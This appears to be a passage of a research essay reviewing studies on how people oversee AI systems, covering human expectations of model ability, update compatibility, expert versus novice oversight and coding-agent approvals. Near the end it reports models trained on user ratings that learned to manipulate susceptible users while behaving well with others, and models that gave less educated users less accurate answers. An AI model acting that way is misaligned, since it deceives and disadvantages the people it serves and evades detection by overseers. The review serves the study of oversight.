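Suppose the company behind the coding agent releases a new version that can do everything the old one could and more. The engineer and the beginner decide which jobs to give the agent, and a more impressive agent may tempt them to hand over jobs it can't do, even though both would presumably expect to benefit from the new version.

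Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that this can make a model worse in use even when it is better on every test. They then tried to measure whether large language models have this problem.

### Fixed questions and chosen questions

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions. Its score is

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

where the sum covers every question x, and:

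- p(x) is the share of the test that question x makes up.
- f(x) is the answer that the model, f, gives to x.
- t(x, f(x)) is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Outside a test, people choose what to ask. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share that question x makes up of everything people ask model f. This gives the model's performance under human deployment:

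Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

The difference is that h depends on the model. If one model correctly answers every question that another does, it scores at least as well on any fixed test, because no term in its sum is smaller. This isn't guaranteed when people use the models, because they may ask each one different things.

To prove this, suppose people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the worse model only a question it gets right. The better model then scores 0 and the worse one scores 1. This works for any such pair of models, unless the better one is perfect or the worse one gets everything wrong. Nobody would choose questions this way, though, so the proof shows only that being better on every question doesn't guarantee better results in use.

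Vafa and colleagues also give a more realistic example, about mathematics. Here it is with simple numbers added:

| | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong |
| Score on a fixed test, one third each | 33% | 67% |
| What the user trusts it with | Arithmetic only | All three equally |
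| Score in use | 100% | 67% |

The user's mistake is understandable. Students learn single-variable calculus first, so a person who can do the multivariable kind can nearly always do both.

But the score in use is a percentage of only the questions people hand over to the model. Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. The narrow model gets 100 right and leaves 200 for the user to answer some other way. The broad model gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −c and an unasked question is worth 0, the narrow model's total is 100 and the broad model's is 200 − 100c. The broad model is then worse only if c is above 1, that is, if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

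A user who knew about the gap would get 200 right answers from the broad model and no wrong ones. So the broad model is better for anyone who knows about the gap and may be worse for someone who doesn't, much as agents A and B suited different people in the earlier example.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

Vafa and colleagues assume that people decide what to trust a model with by seeing how it answers some questions and guessing how it would do on others. They call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f), which is the probability a person gives to model f answering x correctly after seeing its answer to x′. They describe a model as aligned with this function if people can tell, after a few interactions, which questions it is equipped to answer. Alignment in this sense is a relation between a model and people, and it is different from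 intent alignment.

To study the function, they ran an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 of these generalizations.

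For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and concentrated on those in later rounds. BERT scored 0.81 at distinguishing such pairs from the rest among new pairs, where guessing would score 0.5. A rule that used only whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60. So people generalize in fairly regular ways that a program can learn.

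BERT predicted that people would be more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). In a smaller experiment with chemistry and logic questions, people's confidence was a better guide to other people's performance than to that of language models.

### GPT-4 and the small model

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched their answers. The score for one question is

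yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's confidence that it will be right. People therefore score well by being confident in right answers and doubtful about wrong ones. The number α sets how much the wrong answers count. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 represents a 50% threshold and α = 99 a 99% threshold. The researchers divide the average by its maximum, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

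| Confidence the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% threshold. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, and Alpaca, a small model, had the best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, so people do worse with them when mistakes have serious consequences.

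The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4 was still ahead at the 90% threshold, and at 99% it trailed Alpaca by only 0.013, in an estimate from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The confidence in these scores is also an estimate. The researchers used BERT to predict what people would have believed after seeing each model's answers, because the survey never named a model and no participant reported confidence in GPT-4 or Alpaca. They acknowledge that the function may differ from person to person and that they studied it only in the aggregate. This matters a good deal if the engineer and the beginner draw different lessons from the same answer.

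The score also mostly hides how many answers were wrong, because it is divided by the maximum. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those answers. People were apparently about 62% confident in GPT-4 where it was wrong and about 61% confident in Alpaca where it was wrong. Suppose a strong model gets 30 questions in 100 wrong and a weak one gets 60 wrong. If people accepted wrong answers at those rates, they would accept about 19 from the strong model and 37 from the weak one.

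These results suggest that people's confidence was no better placed with GPT-4 than with Alpaca, a much weaker model, but they don't show that anyone would have been better off with Alpaca.

### Mistakes where people expect success

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues raised a related worry in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who did not co-write the paper, summarised the finding for Science Media Centre Spain. Larger and more extensively trained models tended to do better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simpler questions. They also tended to give plausible wrong answers when they could have avoided the question.

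The same work found that human ratings of difficulty are a good guide to a model's errors. Both findings can be true, because a model can make fewer mistakes on easy questions than on hard ones and still make too many for people to stop checking the easy ones.

When a new model wrongly answers questions that an older one declined, its users can be worse off, because anyone can notice a refusal but a wrong answer can be missed. Suppose the old model gets 60 questions in 100 right, declines 30 and gets 10 wrong, while the new one gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The new model is more capable, but its users have twice as many wrong answers to find. AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* quotes Schellaert as saying that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely on models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers at different levels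 of difficulty.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect an AI to succeed in the wrong places because they judge it as they would a person, taking failure on an easy task as a bad sign and success on a hard one as a good sign. They call this human projection. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the 414 school mathematics problems they tested, compared with 67% for people. A problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it, yet participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people find hard.

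In another of their experiments, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then settled on a final policy:

| | Human success | AI success |
|---|---|---|
| Problems people find easy | 78% | 66% |
| Problems people find hard | 23% | 66% |

The best policy is to use the AI only for the hard problems. If half the problems are hard, this gives 72% success, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything. Yet 34% of participants used it for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented the same AI as a black box. So people can overuse a capable AI even after dozens of rounds of feedback, partly because of how the developer presents it.

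Projection can also put people off a good AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that mostly gave useful ones. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot rather than one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw more reasonable mistakes.

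A later experiment didn't find this reaction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI draw diagrams and make mistakes on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They could then bid for the chance to use it and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Participants bid less after seeing more errors (27 cents after one error in ten, 21 cents after five in ten). But the average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

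Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether an AI's abilities match what people expected and how clearly people can see those abilities. Everyone knows what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is nothing like a person. In their experiment, both patterns of error were probably easy to see. If they are right, a model with strange weaknesses need not be a problem for someone who has learned them, as the overseer-relative account would predict.

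### When an update makes the pair worse

A user who has learned an AI's weaknesses can lose the benefit of that knowledge when the developer changes the AI. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

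Suppose the old version makes 50 mistakes across 1,000 patients, all of them about younger patients. The doctor checks those patients herself and corrects every mistake. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but they are all about elderly patients, whom she no longer checks, so 20 mistakes now reach patients, up from none.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

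Here h₁(x) and h₂(x) are the old and new versions' recommendations for case x, and A is 1 if a recommendation is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the share of the old version's correct recommendations that the new version also gets right. For the doctor, that is 930/950, or about 0.98. This is a high score, but it doesn't account for where she has stopped checking.

Under a stricter definition, an update is locally compatible with a person's mental model if the new version is right wherever the old one was right and the person trusted it. The doctor's update fails this test, but it would pass for a colleague who had always checked the elderly patients herself, so local compatibility is a property of the pairing. An update that introduces no new mistakes is compatible with everyone's mental model, and the developer can establish this by comparing the two versions, without studying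 any users. Bansal and colleagues say that avoiding all new mistakes is difficult in practice.

They tested the effect in their assembly-line game, where workers learn an AI's error boundary by playing. Halfway through 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the update only removed errors, workers earned more. When it also introduced new errors, they did worse than workers whose AI had not improved. Their performance stabilised as they learned the new error pattern, so the damage from an update may be temporary if people find out about their mistakes quickly, though the doctor might not find out for months.

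Ordinary retraining can produce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every program more accurate overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old version had got right made updates more compatible, up to a point, with little loss of accuracy.

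### Counting the same evidence twice

A better AI can also mislead people who know roughly how accurate it is. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to overlap between what the AI knows and what the person knows. If the beginner and the coding agent both learned about passwords from the same bad tutorial, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

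In their model, a person and an AI each have some evidence about a yes-or-no question. The strength of the evidence is τ_H for the human and τ_A for the AI, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap simply adds the two together. The chance that they reach the right answer is Φ(r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

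r = (τ_H + τ_A) / √(2(τ_H + τ_A + 2λτ_A))

The last term in the denominator is the penalty for double counting. If a person is right 76% of the time alone (τ_H = 1) and the AI has 90% overlap with them, the pair's accuracy falls from 76% to 75% as the AI's own accuracy improves from 50% to 65%. The AI has to reach about 74% on its own before the pair is again as accurate as the person alone.

So a more capable AI can make this person less accurate, but the effect is small here and occurs only while the AI is far weaker than the person. With full trust, the formula implies that further improvement always helps once τ_A is more than a third of τ_H. This mechanism therefore gives little reason to worry about today's strongest models on tasks where they already outperform their users.

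Kong and colleagues also analysed data on 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a small, less capable Llama model, both from 2024. Help from an AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. But people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, which was the main reason people using GPT-4o did worse than it would have done alone.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

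Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and AI has improved a great deal since then. For their separate list of examples, Zhou and colleagues tried several models from late 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found the same kinds of mistakes, but hand-picked examples can't show how common those mistakes were.

More recent models still succeed at some tasks that people find hard and fail at some that people find easy. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students. In one domain, over 90% of the models solved nearly a third of the questions in the group that people found hardest. In *ActiveVision*, a test of visual tasks such as counting faces or regions in a picture, three people averaged 96%. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported in July that the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5,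 scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% despite its strength in reasoning and coding, a result that someone who had watched it write software would probably not have predicted.

Some models have become more consistent. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models keep following an instruction when its details change slightly. On word limits, GPT-5 fell only from 96% to 88% under this stricter standard, while the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. Results for agents are less encouraging. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models released over about two years and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their measures include whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time. When it doesn't, people have trouble learning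 what to expect from it, because its past success at a task is a poor guide to whether it will succeed again.

Models differ in how often they answer when they should hold back. *Relay-Bench* (2026), a test of chained problems, gave no reward for abstaining, yet its results suggest that Claude Opus 4.7 was more inclined to avoid making things up than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude also scored lower on it relative to its results on another hard test. A buyer who compared only the scores would have passed over the model whose failures are easier to notice.

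People's ability to catch the remaining mistakes seems to vary with the task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking requests for court rulings against defendants who never responded. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its bad advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw AI suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. The model had low confidence on those questions, so people had less to guide them than usual. The court reviewers may have done better because they could compare each requirement with the documents.

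Falling error rates do put a limit on how much worse off people can be. In the earlier two-agent example, the beginner missed 30 of agent B's failures per 1,000 tasks. Any agent that fails fewer than 30 times on the same tasks would leave him with fewer uncaught failures, even if he caught none of them. (The failures could still be more serious ones.)

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which an AI is reliable near the things it knows and unreliable in the gaps between them. He compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but people spend 80% of the crossing on the long ones, so they experience an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves this to 3.4 metres. The bridge is just as uneven,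 with 80% of the crossing still on the longer spans, but someone who can tolerate an average of 6 metres can now cross without knowing where the supports are. Gans finds that knowing an AI's weak spots becomes less valuable once the AI is good enough to use blindly.

Both arguments hold the tasks fixed, but h(x|f) changes with the model. If the new agent builds the booking site without faults, the beginner may next ask it to take card payments and store the pupils' medical notes. He would then be using a better agent for work where one missed failure would do much more harm.

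## Can the same model be aligned for an expert and not for a novice?

The overseer-relative account predicts that one model can be aligned for the engineer and not for the beginner. Suppose her websites really do turn out safer than his, although both use the same coding agent. There are three ways this could happen:

- *Catching.* The agent makes the same mistakes for both of them, but she anticipates and catches more.
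- *Asking.* She gives the agent different work or different instructions, so it makes fewer mistakes in the first place.
- *Treatment.* The agent behaves differently towards her because of who she seems to be, even when the request is the same.

One could tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the novice sends the expert his finished website and she finds security holes he missed, the difference comes from her ability to spot problems. If he pastes in her instructions and gets a safer website, it comes from what she asks for. If they send identical requests but the agent builds her a safer website because a file on her computer mentions her job, it comes from how the agent treats each of them.

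The account describes only catching. Differences in asking concern the inputs a model receives, and differences in treatment may be a fault of the model that only some users encounter. Catching and asking can overlap, though. When she specifies who may read the customer records because she knows the agent would otherwise decide for itself, her understanding of the agent affects what she asks.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

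The best data on how people supervise an agent in everyday use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users can approve each action before the agent takes it. They can also let it act without approval and interrupt when they want to change something. New and experienced users do this differently:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
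|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users check fewer actions in advance but step in nearly twice as often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. On the overseer-relative account, we would expect something similar, because a person who knows where an agent tends to go wrong can pay less attention to its other actions.

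There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the settings. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been unusual from the start.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. They supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Fewer interventions can be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

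A beginner who approves every action himself won't catch problems if he can't read the commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, though most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic also changed the default on several plans with that August 2026 announcement, so the figures for new users describe an earlier version of the product.

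None of this measures how many mistakes each group missed, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know which answers are wrong.

### Who notices when the AI is wrong?

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

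| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists of all experience levels were about equally accurate when the simulated AI system's suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to get the right answer. They all received suggestions from the same system, so differences in how they asked for help or how the system treated them can't explain the gap.

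A radiologist's experience therefore makes more difference to average accuracy when the AI is wrong more often. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, these figures imply average accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced radiologists and 71% for very experienced ones. If only 2% were wrong and people reacted in the same way, the averages would be about 79% and 82%. This is an interaction effect, because improving the AI helps inexperienced radiologists more.

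*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI outputs more often. It adds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check.

Specialists can still be misled. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians a system that answered questions and cited its sources. The physicians first answered on their own. They then saw the system's answer, judged whether the citations supported it, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

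In 48 cases, however, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. When no citation seemed to support the system's answer, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a citation. But physicians clearly found some of the system's mistakes harder to spot than others.

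Experts also sometimes go against correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of a condition of the oesophagus, experts were less likely than non-experts to correct a wrong diagnosis after a correct suggestion from the AI, and more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with. Both differences only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042).

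We can't judge overseers only by how many of an AI's mistakes they catch, because anyone can catch them all by rejecting everything it produces. A good overseer also has to keep the right answers, and experience seems to help less reliably with that than with rejecting the wrong ones.

### Experts who misjudge what the AI does for them

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) stresses that they worked on real tasks from live open-source projects. METR randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether the developer could use AI.

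METR (2026) reports in a later update that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, according to a summary by the blogger Philipp Dubach (2026). A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developer thought it had taken about 80.

These developers were experts in their domain and still misjudged whether the AI was speeding them up or slowing them down. But the trial measured speed, not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught. Someone can misjudge how long it takes to check an AI's code and still check it well, and some of the extra time may have gone into careful checking.

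The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers even these results unreliable, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were dropping out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thinks developers probably gained more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It still warns that developers' own estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable, so the earlier finding that developers misjudge how AI affects their speed has held up better than the measurement of the effect itself.

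### Novices who gain the most

Novices often gain more from AI than experts do, which may seem strange if people need to understand an AI to benefit from it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The 2023 working paper put the gain for novice and low-skilled workers at 34% and suggested that the AI was passing on the habits of the best workers.

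Medical studies have found similar results. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke care, found that AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. Expert specialists did well without it and showed no clear gain. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) also found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, though biased suggestions markedly reduced that gain.

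These results are compatible with novices being worse at catching mistakes. The net effect of AI advice is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the advice corrected 110 of 736 answers and made 23 wrong, a net gain of 87. Novices start with more wrong answers, so the AI has more to correct.

Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A novice who would get 50 right alone copies every answer, and an expert who would get 85 right alone catches half of the AI's mistakes and replaces them with the right answer:

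| Out of 100 questions (invented figures) | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 50 | 85 |
| Right with the AI | 90 | 95 |
| Gain | 40 | 10 |
| AI mistakes missed | 10 | 5 |

The novice gains four times as much as the expert and misses twice as many of the AI's mistakes. So the gains reported by Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't refute the overseer-relative account. They do weaken the conclusion someone might draw from it that novices should avoid models they can't check, because a beginner who turns down an AI-built website he can't check may build a worse one himself.

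### Domain expertise or familiarity with the AI?

There is now a fair amount of evidence on the value of knowing the field and of having experience with the agent, but hardly any study compares the two directly. Such a study might test whether a senior engineer on her first day with the agent oversees it better than a hobbyist who has used it for a year but can't read code.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate how well each user understood the task. By this standard, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. "Verified success" meant that the model judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests:

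| Share of sessions | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

The comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject and whether the user worked in software. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

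That is mildly encouraging for the music school's beginner, who may know exactly how lessons, terms and cancellations should work. He could oversee the booking calendar competently but still do a poor job of overseeing the customer records on the same website.

But the link between expertise and success comes partly from how the two were rated. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so catching mistakes made a user look more expert. The user's approval could also count as evidence of success, so a website that exposed its customers' details could be rated a success if a beginner said he was happy with it.

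Developers with more general programming experience also wrote more secure code in an experiment by Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. The researchers asked 159 freelance and other developers to write a small web application with user accounts, using either Google's Gemini or no AI. The estimated effect of experience combines both groups, so it doesn't show that experience helped anyone catch Gemini's mistakes.

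Experience in security specifically made no significant difference. These are the average scores for submissions that worked, out of 5:

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
| Some security experience | 1.81 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

The people who knew least about security appear to have gained most from the AI, but the groups had only 17 to 31 members. Experience was self-reported and could mean just having taken a course. One participant admitted not knowing enough to tell whether Gemini's code was insecure. In every group, at least 93% of submissions were open to an attack in which another website sends requests in a logged-in user's name.

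There is less evidence on AI familiarity. An Economic Index report by Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer got successful responses more often. The Decoder reports a difference of about 4 percentage points after adjusting for the task, the model and the user's country. This is smaller than the gap between novice and intermediate users of Claude Code, but the two reports measured success differently and in different products.

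Whether people find out when an AI was wrong may matter more than how long they have used it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which an AI advised people, comparing human-AI pairs with the better of the two working alone. Pairs tended to do better on this comparison when people learned how their decisions had turned out. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone.

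Feedback isn't always enough, though. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or weakly sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned the outcome each time.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. Members of the public had made the same mistake in a 2025 study. The physicians' medical knowledge couldn't help them because the researchers had invented both the drug and the disease. Their scientific training might have helped, since they only needed to compare recoveries with and without the drug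 in each group, but it apparently wasn't enough.

Working with an AI may also be a general skill, separate from domain expertise and from knowledge of a particular system. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes work in which Riedl and Weidmann estimated people's ability to solve problems alone and with an AI, and found that the two abilities were distinct. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and intend, predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone. With theory of mind set to zero in the statistical model, access to the AI had no detectable benefit.

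This is probably the best support for the idea that modelling an AI is a separate skill, but the researchers measured whether people solved problems, not whether they noticed the AI's failures. In practice, overseers seem to use whatever relevant knowledge they have. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that scholars testing a question-answering system drew on both their subject knowledge and their past experience of chatbots, and adjusted their expectations as the session went on.

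So the senior engineer on her first day is probably the better overseer when the agent's work needs expert judgement, and the hobbyist has the advantage only where he can recognise a failure once he knows where to look. He could check the dates in the calendar, for example, but he couldn't understand the access rules for the customer records.

### When users ask for different things

Some of experts' apparent advantage comes from the work they bring. Newcomers to Claude tend to ask for things like haikus, sports scores and party food, according to The Decoder. In Anthropic's study of expertise, one prompt from a typical novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, among other things, each step on the five-point scale of expertise came with only about 9% more actions and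 13% more output. Over four steps, that comes to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, far less than the unadjusted gaps.

How people describe a problem also affects how well a model performs. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a 2026 study, tested six models on medical cases with simulated patients. Each model's accuracy changed by no more than 6 percentage points when it had an ordinary conversation instead of answering a single question. But all six diagnosed much worse when the simulated patient showed cognitive biases.

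Experts can also mislead a model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model may repeat a clinician's own diagnosis as though it had reached it independently. If the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician is then less likely to notice, because the AI appears to confirm it. This is the double counting that Kong and colleagues described, except that the AI gets its evidence from the person it is advising.

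In all these cases, a different user could get the same result by typing the same words. A model that diagnoses well only when patients describe their symptoms without bias has that weakness with every user.

### When the model treats users differently

An AI that is trying to help will sometimes treat people differently. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same questions about quitting smoking in April and May 2026, each time adding a sentence about the person asking. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than they gave novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, covering 4.17 of seven kinds of fact for novices and 2.74 for experts. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with 4.72 for novices and 4.92 for experts.

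A lung specialist already knows about nicotine patches, so a chatbot that doesn't mention them may still serve him well. Answering differently by age may also be appropriate. GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds, which may be reasonable because US regulators haven't approved these medicines for adolescents. The invented users also had different jobs and smoking histories, so Yousefi and colleagues don't attribute the differences in answers to age or expertise alone.

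A model that gives some people worse answers is harder to excuse. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models of the time answered less accurately when the user seemed to have less education or weaker English, and least accurately when both were true. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. Current models may not have the same fault, and Yousefi and colleagues measured the number of facts mentioned rather than accuracy. But where the fault does exist, people with less education get less accurate answers and may also find it harder to notice the errors.

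The most worrying case is a model that learns to treat people differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to obtain good ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the others.

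If a company tried such a model on 50 randomly chosen users, there would be a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none was susceptible. The 98% of users who aren't susceptible could predict quite well how the model would behave towards them, and would have no reason to complain. Under a simple overseer-relative account, the model might therefore count as aligned for nearly everyone.

A model that manipulates novices but not experts seems misaligned for both. A shopkeeper who short-changes only the customers who can't count is still dishonest when he gives the others the right change. Similarly, a model that manipulates people whenever it can get away with it has a fault in its aims, and every copy has that fault, whoever is using it. Differences between users help explain where the fault appears, but they don't make it a property of the pairing.

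### More aligned for an expert?

The mammogram experiment is the closest to a direct test of the prediction, and it supports the weak version of the account because the same wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more than experienced ones. But the experiment involved no AI, so it can't show whether an AI was trying to do what the radiologists wanted.

Most of the other studies measured usefulness, such as successful coding sessions, quicker replies to customers and correct diagnoses. These results provide little evidence about alignment under Christiano's definition, which concerns only what a model is trying to do. They are relevant under the strong version but incomplete, because few of the studies counted the failures that users missed.

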